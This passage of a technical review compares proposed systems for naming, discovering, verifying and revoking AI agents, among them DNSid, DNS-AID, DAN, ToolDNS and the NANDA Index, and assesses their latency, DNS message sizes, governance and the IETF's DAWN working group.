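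Such a log proves that nobody altered the entries, but not that they were true or complete. A compromised helper could leave out a payment or invent a reason for it. Records from the hotel and the card company are better evidence because the helper doesn't write them. A signature in the log shows only which key someone used, and the thief had the helper's key from 12:00.

Raskar and colleagues also want companies that have a private agent directory to be able to use public ones, with an administrator setting the order in which an agent searches them. For example, a company's purchasing agent that needs a translator would search the internal directory first and a public one only if it found nothing. Each outside search would leave a record that the security team could verify. Many companies already do this kind of ordered search with DNS, using internal name servers that pass unknown names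 on to the public system.

These records would show when an agent searched outside the company and what it was looking for. They would not show which documents it then sent to the translator, and an agent that already had the translator's address could skip the directory. To control what its agents send and to whom, a company would have to check traffic as it leaves the network. The search itself can also expose information, since a request for a translator of Korean merger contracts reveals a good deal about the company's plans to whoever runs the public directory.

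"Upgrade or Switch" calls for directories to enforce resource budgets and "kill-switch policies". A directory can remove an agent's entry or mark it as revoked, which stops new partners from finding the agent. But the agent's program keeps running, and partners that have stored its address can still reach it. Someone at the company that hosts the program has to shut it down. Directories are similarly limited in enforcing budgets, because they handle lookups and have no record of how much computing power or money an agent uses.

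A shutdown rule at the directory would also give its operator power over every agent listed there. Raskar and colleagues object to hosting platforms having that kind of power, but they do not say who should be allowed to remove an agent or how its owner could appeal.

### Finding the person responsible

Logs and revocation help hold someone accountable only if the agent's identifier is linked to a legal person, meaning a human or an organisation that can be sued. Anyone can generate a new key instantly, so even a perfect record of a key's actions may not identify who is responsible.

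DNSid, which Identity Digital (2026) launched in April, tries to make this link using existing domain names. The company's Innovation Labs division runs the project. Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, joined the DNSid advisory council in July, shortly after leaving Google (Innovation Labs, 2026). He is one of six advisers (Domain Name Wire, 2026), and the specification's only listed author is Naveed Ihsanullah, the division's chief technology officer.

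Ihsanullah (2026), in *DNS-Anchored Durable Identity for AI Agents (DNSid)*, gives each agent a domain name and ties it to the domain of an accountable owner. The text published by the IETF (2026), the internet's main standards body, sets out how to check an agent. For the travel company's helper, a hotel would:

1. Fetch a DNS record under the helper's name. It gives the owner's domain and the web addresses of the owner's key, the helper's key, a status page and a history log.
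2. Fetch the owner's key and confirm that it signed the record.
3. Connect to the helper's domain and check its web certificate in the usual way.
4. Find the log entry that both the owner's key and the helper's key signed when the company registered the helper.
5. Ask the status page whether the helper is still active.

The hotel must check the status again before each new interaction, but it decides what counts as a new interaction and how old an answer may be. If the status page is down, the hotel must not treat the helper as verified, though it may still accept the booking at its own risk. The specification states that "DNSid does not enforce revocation". If the hotel accepts answers up to ten minutes old, a thief may have up to ten minutes before the hotel detects a revocation, the same as with a proof that is valid for ten minutes.

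DNSid shows that a faster status check can work alongside web certificates. The certificates protect the connections to the key and status pages, and the owner cancels the agent without changing the certificates. This weakens the argument that slow certificate revocation requires a new naming system.

The log records past ownership, which neither DNS nor a certificate does. Ihsanullah gives the example of an agent that signs a financial report and then shuts down. Months later, an auditor could find out who owned the agent when it signed and whether its key was valid then, even if the domain had since changed owners. But the specification doesn't choose a log technology or define a working log, so two companies may be unable to read each other's logs until they agree on a format.

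Under DNSid, whoever registered the owner's domain is ultimately responsible. Raskar and colleagues consider domain registration "an unacceptable foundation" for trust between agents, because most public records now hide the owner and registrants largely vouch for their own identity. Ihsanullah sees hiding the owner as good for privacy, and notes that finding the real owner may require asking the domain seller or taking legal action. That could work for a dispute over a large contract, but it is slow for one over a $300 hotel room, and it fails if the registrant gave a false name.

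Individuals are also hard to hold accountable this way. When a platform hosts agents for its users, DNSid identifies the platform as the responsible party, and the platform has to work out which user was behind an agent. A hotel would at least know to contact the platform. But most people have no domain of their own, so their agents would still depend on a platform for identity.

Identity Digital runs domain registries and sells domain names, and the specification describes accountability and privacy as strongest when every agent has its own registered domain. Companies can also use subdomains of a domain they already own at no extra cost. Ihsanullah submitted the specification to the IETF as an individual draft. The IETF has not endorsed it, and it expires on 31 December 2026 unless a new version replaces it.

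## The upgrade, switch and hybrid options, and the designs proposed since

Raskar and colleagues list four ways to upgrade the web and four ways to switch away from it, then compare the two routes in a table. In shortened form, their comparison is:

| | Upgrade | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | IPv6 addresses, with grouped routes | IDs computed from a hash, which a new peer-to-peer network looks up |
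| Spreading changes | DNS Push, with a target of under 1 second worldwide | Servers pass changes to each other in "milliseconds" |
| Trust | Web certificates tied to a list of the agent's software, with trust scores in RDAP | Decentralized identifiers and signed credentials |
| Finding a capability | Signed capability hashes in DNS records | Search by function, such as "/translate-en-es" |
| Governance | ICANN, which coordinates domain names, and the IETF | Many registries with public logs |
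| Time needed | 12 to 18 months | 3 to 5 years |
| Works with today's software | Yes, largely | Partly, through gateways |

Switching would probably gain less speed than the table implies. Light in optical fibre takes about 100 milliseconds to travel halfway round the world, so no directory can spread a change everywhere in a few milliseconds. A new system might take a few hundred milliseconds, while the upgrade's target is under a second. Raskar and his coauthors measured neither time.

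The 12-to-18-month estimate for IPv6 and DNS Push ends in December 2026. IPv6 alone would have had to more than double its share of traffic in that time. DNS records designed for agents are not ready either. The charter of the IETF's working group on agent discovery, *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), dates from October 2026, and the group has not yet produced a standard. It is too early to check the estimate for switching, which ends between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

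Raskar and colleagues favour the hybrid option but examine it least. Their introduction describes a hybrid as a gradual mix of old and new systems. But the only one they work out, a "tiered hybrid index", appears among the switch options and has no column in the table. It combines two new kinds of directory, central ones for safety-critical agents and federated ones for the rest, rather than old and new systems. Gateways between the directories would sign and store proofs about agents.

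The paper gives no cost, timetable or governance plan for this design, and it doesn't specify how much of DNS the design would keep. Someone would also have to decide which agents count as critical. A gateway that stores proofs may keep accepting an agent after it has been revoked.

### Identifiers that do not depend on a domain

Decentralized identifiers (DIDs) are a W3C standard for identifiers whose owners prove control with a key. The owner of an AI travel agent would publish a document that links the agent's identifier to a public key. When the agent contacted a hotel, the hotel would fetch the document, send a random number and check that the agent could sign it.

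This proves only that the agent holds the key. To learn more, the hotel could ask for a verifiable credential, which is a signed statement about the agent from an issuer. A travel association might certify that the agent belongs to a particular company and passed a payments test in May. The hotel would check the signature, the expiry date and the association's list of revoked credentials. It would still have to decide whether to trust the association. Raskar and colleagues acknowledge that switching "fragments trust anchors".

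They also count more than 150 DID methods, each with its own way of storing and fetching the document. A hotel that supports five methods can't check an agent that uses a sixth. The authors suggest that a "super-router" may have to connect them all, which would bring back some of the central control that DIDs are supposed to avoid. Some DIDs also depend on DNS. The sample record in the NANDA Index proposal identifies its provider as did:web:salesforce.com, and software resolves a did:web identifier by fetching a file from the company's website.

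Search by capability would be a bigger change. A client would ask for a function, such as translation from English to Spanish, and receive a ranked list of agents with signed evidence that they can do it. The signature could show who tested an agent and when, but not whether it still translates well after its owner changes the model. Whoever ran the ranking would also have a lot of influence over which agents got work.

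### Publishing agents in DNS

DNS for AI Discovery (DNS-AID) is a worked-out version of the upgrade. Mozley, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *DNS for AI Discovery*, use SVCB, an existing type of DNS record that can hold connection details as well as an address. A client that knows a hotel's domain but not its booking agent would:

1. Look up a fixed name under the hotel's domain, which points to the hotel's list of agents.
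2. Fetch the list and choose the booking agent.
3. Look up the booking agent's SVCB record. It gives the address, the protocol the agent uses, and the location and hash of a description of what the agent can do.
4. If the hotel publishes one, fetch a second record with a fingerprint of the certificate that the agent should present.
5. Connect to the agent and check its certificate.

A client that already knows the agent's name starts at step 3. A client that knows neither the agent nor the hotel needs an outside search service, which DNS-AID doesn't provide. Mozley and colleagues also warn that a genuine record can lead to a malicious agent, and that the description may contain a prompt injection. Their proposal would improve discovery but leave judgments about trust to other systems.

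Verisign, which runs the .com and .net registries, has a competing proposal. *DNS-Based Agent Naming (DAN)* (Seethiraju, Thakar and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent's protocol, capabilities, web address and certificate fingerprint into one new type of DNS record. A second new type lists the agents that a domain's owner wants to advertise. The design takes fewer lookups than DNS-AID and keeps clients from receiving only part of the information they need.

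DAN requires DNSSEC, which uses signatures to show that a DNS record came from the domain's owner and that nobody changed it. Clients must reject any agent record that fails this check. DNS-AID recommends DNSSEC but can work without it. Mozley and colleagues think requiring certificate fingerprints in DNS would be too strict for the general internet, because too few domains publish them.

The Agent Name Service (ANS) combines DNS with a separate registry. According to *Efficient and Secure Discovery for AI Agents* (Seethiraju, Thakar and colleagues, 2026), an ANS client looks up the agent's domain, its certificate fingerprint and several other records, and then contacts the registry. Each extra server adds delay and another possible point of failure.

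### Whether an agent's details fit in one DNS message

The same Verisign study tested whether everything a client needs would fit in a single DNS reply. DNS operators try to keep replies under 1,232 bytes, because networks may split larger ones into fragments, some of which get lost. Few public agents exist to measure, so the researchers used 119,757 web addresses of ordinary online services and 62,739 entries for MCP tool servers. Their deliberately cautious estimate adds up as follows:

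| Part of the reply | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Web address (90% are this long or shorter) | 108 |
| List of capabilities | 494 |
| Protocol | 7 |
| DNSSEC signature and related fields | 296 |
| Certificate fingerprint | 35 |
| Other DNS overhead | 86 |
| Total | 1,026 |

The total is 83% of the limit. The DAN proposal cites this study for a figure of less than half, which is true only of the first three rows.

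If the rest of the reply stays the same, it has room for about 700 bytes of capabilities. The list for a server at the 95th percentile takes 572 characters, but at the 99th it takes 1,918, so the lists for between 1% and 5% of servers would not fit. Clients of those servers would have to repeat the request over TCP, which allows longer replies but takes more round trips. The percentages cover only the 13,607 entries in which the researchers could detect tools. The researchers counted the names of tools without their descriptions, so a client might learn that a server offers "search" but not what it searches.

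This is reasonable evidence that a basic agent record fits in DNS. Seethiraju and colleagues also propose testing speed but did not do so, and record size does not affect how quickly an owner can revoke an agent. All four researchers work for Verisign, which would benefit if every agent needed a domain name. The IETF's list of drafts shows two intellectual-property disclosures for DAN, so patents may cover parts of it.

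The estimate may not hold with signatures that resist quantum computers. It assumes a 256-byte RSA signature and leaves room for one of up to about 460 bytes. ML-DSA, the main post-quantum signature that the US standards agency NIST published as FIPS 204 in 2024, takes at least 2,420 bytes. That would bring the reply to roughly 3,200 bytes, more than two and a half times the limit. All of DNSSEC has this problem, but it matters more for a design whose main advantage is fitting into one small message.

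### ToolDNS and search by description

Chen (2026), in *AI Tool Discovery at Scale*, proposes ToolDNS, which would add to DNS the capability search that DNS-AID and DAN leave out. An agent attaches a request such as "historical weather Hong Kong" to a DNS query. The servers for .tools use a small language model to choose the best category, perhaps weather.tools. The servers for that category choose a narrower one, and the last server returns matching tools.

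In a test with about 25,000 tools, two rounds of choosing cut the number left to compare by 95%. Chen also reports that ToolDNS found the right kind of tool more often than a standard search that compares the request with every tool. But any tool in the correct subcategory counted as a hit, even if it couldn't do the job. The test also favoured a system built on categories, because Chen had removed more than 17,000 of the original 54,700 tools that didn't fit a category.

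The speed result is much harder to believe. ToolDNS took 5.62 milliseconds per query, against 2,036 for AgentDNS, another proposed directory, and 2,043 for ANS. Chen built simplified versions of both rivals and does not describe the network used in the test. The rivals exchanged about 15 more packets per query than ToolDNS, which would not normally take two seconds. They also finished within 8 milliseconds of each other, so a fixed delay in the test set-up may explain most of the gap. ToolDNS's 5.62 milliseconds is also far less than the 44 or so that an ordinary uncached DNS lookup takes on the internet.

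ToolDNS needs new software, although Chen presents it as needing no new infrastructure. The .tools servers have to run the matching model, and resolvers have to pass the request along and rewrite the name at each step. Chen expects the search to fail with an ordinary resolver. Someone would also have to take charge of .tools, where anyone can already register an ordinary domain name.

Chen dismisses NANDA as "over-engineered middleware" that still depends on a global index. The complaint about complexity is fair, since a NANDA lookup can involve four services. Chen's claim that NANDA has the same scaling problem as searching every tool is weaker, because a client normally gives the NANDA Index an exact name.

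### One lookup through the NANDA Index

Raskar, Chari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DNS*, describe the directory that Project NANDA wants to build. Their main example is a translation agent from the software company Salesforce. To reach it, a client would:

1. **Send the agent's name to the index.** The index returns a short signed record called an AgentAddr. It contains the agent's ID, up to three web addresses and a TTL of one hour.
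2. **Fetch the AgentFacts.** This is a longer signed file that lists the agent's abilities, test results, credentials and current endpoints, meaning the addresses where it accepts requests. The client can get it from Salesforce or, for privacy, from another host.
3. **Check the AgentFacts.** The client verifies the signatures and expiry dates, and decides whether it trusts the issuers.
4. **Choose an endpoint and connect.** The AgentFacts may give a fixed address, several that change every few minutes, or a routing service that picks one. The agent can then ask for an OAuth token, the kind of credential that "Upgrade or Switch" criticises for lasting too long.

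The index rarely changes, because Salesforce can move the agent by editing the AgentFacts. A company can also keep its own directory and have the index point to it, an arrangement the authors call a "quilt".

Although *Beyond DNS* argues that DNS cannot support an open web of agents, every web address in the example uses DNS and an ordinary web certificate. The abstract says the design works "without abandoning existing web infrastructure". The NANDA Index is therefore closer to a hybrid than a switch, and it inherits some DNS delays. If the client has to look up the AgentFacts host, the routing service and the endpoint from scratch, DNS alone adds about 130 milliseconds. That fits the paper's target of finding an agent in under a second, but not the milliseconds that *Upgrade or Switch* calls for.

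The example exceeds the design's limit of 120 bytes per index record. Its three web addresses total 158 characters, and the ID, the name and a 64-byte signature bring the record to about 300 bytes. A shorter encoding would help, and even at 300 bytes each, a trillion records would take up 300 terabytes, which a large company could easily store. An ML-DSA signature would be a bigger problem because it alone would be 20 times the limit.

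The promise of "sub-second revocation" has less support. A client that stores the AgentAddr for an hour may keep using it after the index has removed the agent. The authors also propose credentials that last under five minutes, but the thief who booked a $300 room every ten seconds could spend up to another $9,000 in that time. To stop the thief within a second, hotels would have to check the issuer's revocation list before every booking. The authors leave the details of revocation to future work.

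In their example, Salesforce issues a credential that lasts a year for an agent it provides itself. A hotel would learn little from the credential that it couldn't learn from Salesforce's website. Independent issuers would be more useful, but the authors want every issuer to be approved under NANDA's rules or by a recognised authority in its field. That would give the project some power over who can vouch for agents.

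*Beyond DNS* mentions prototype routing services but reports no measurements, so its figures are design estimates by people promoting their own index. The estimates include 10,000 times fewer updates than DNS and 30 to 60 milliseconds of extra delay for private lookups.

The designs differ most in what a client has to know before it starts:

| Design | What the client starts with | Where it finds the details | What has to change |
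|---|---|---|---|
| A2A Agent Card | The agent's domain | A file on that domain's web server | Nothing in DNS |
| DNS-AID | The domain of the agent or its owner | A DNS record and a linked description | Owners publish new records |
| DAN | The domain of the agent or its owner | One DNS record | New record types and wider use of DNSSEC |
| ANS | A name that includes a domain | Several DNS records and a registry | Someone runs the registry |
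| ToolDNS | A description of the task | A chain of .tools servers | New software on servers and resolvers |
| NANDA Index | The agent's name in the index | A signed file at a web address | Someone runs the index, and issuers sign credentials |

### What the IETF has taken on

At the end of October 2026, the IETF's *Document Search* listed 17 active drafts connected with its new DAWN working group, including DAN. DNS-AID is a separate draft whose latest known version, from May, reached its expiry date on 28 November. Its supporters have released working software, described in DNS-AID's *DNS-based Agent Identification and Discovery*, but the software follows an earlier version of the draft. DAN and DNS-AID are both individual submissions that the IETF has not endorsed.

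DAWN will consider DNS as a basis for its standard. Its charter covers discovery on a local network, inside an organisation, and between organisations that already trust each other. It excludes searching the wider internet for agents, managing their identities and judging whether to trust them. So for now, the group will not work on the case that Raskar and colleagues emphasise, in which an agent has to find and assess an unfamiliar one.

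That was a deliberate choice. According to the minutes of a July planning meeting (IETF, 2026), several engineers thought internet-wide search for agents could not work. Jonathan Rosenberg called it "unsolvable", and Eric Rescorla considered it "comically premature" even to ask whether to use DNS.

Raskar attended and told the group that the real question was "what's the hybrid solution?" He suggested that different parties could manage an agent's identity, its description and the machine it runs on. His proposal is more specific than anything in *Upgrade or Switch*, and existing designs already support part of it. With DNS-AID, a hotel can keep its agent's name under its own domain while another company runs the agent. AgentFacts would let a third company host the description.

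Neither DNS-AID nor DAN gives a name to an agent whose owner has no domain. Steven Mih, who had been testing such systems, told the meeting that many agents are in this position. Raskar's coauthor Pradyumna Chari raised a similar concern about services for consumers. The NANDA Index would let individuals register a name such as @agentx directly, but they would then depend on whoever runs the index, much as they now depend on a platform.
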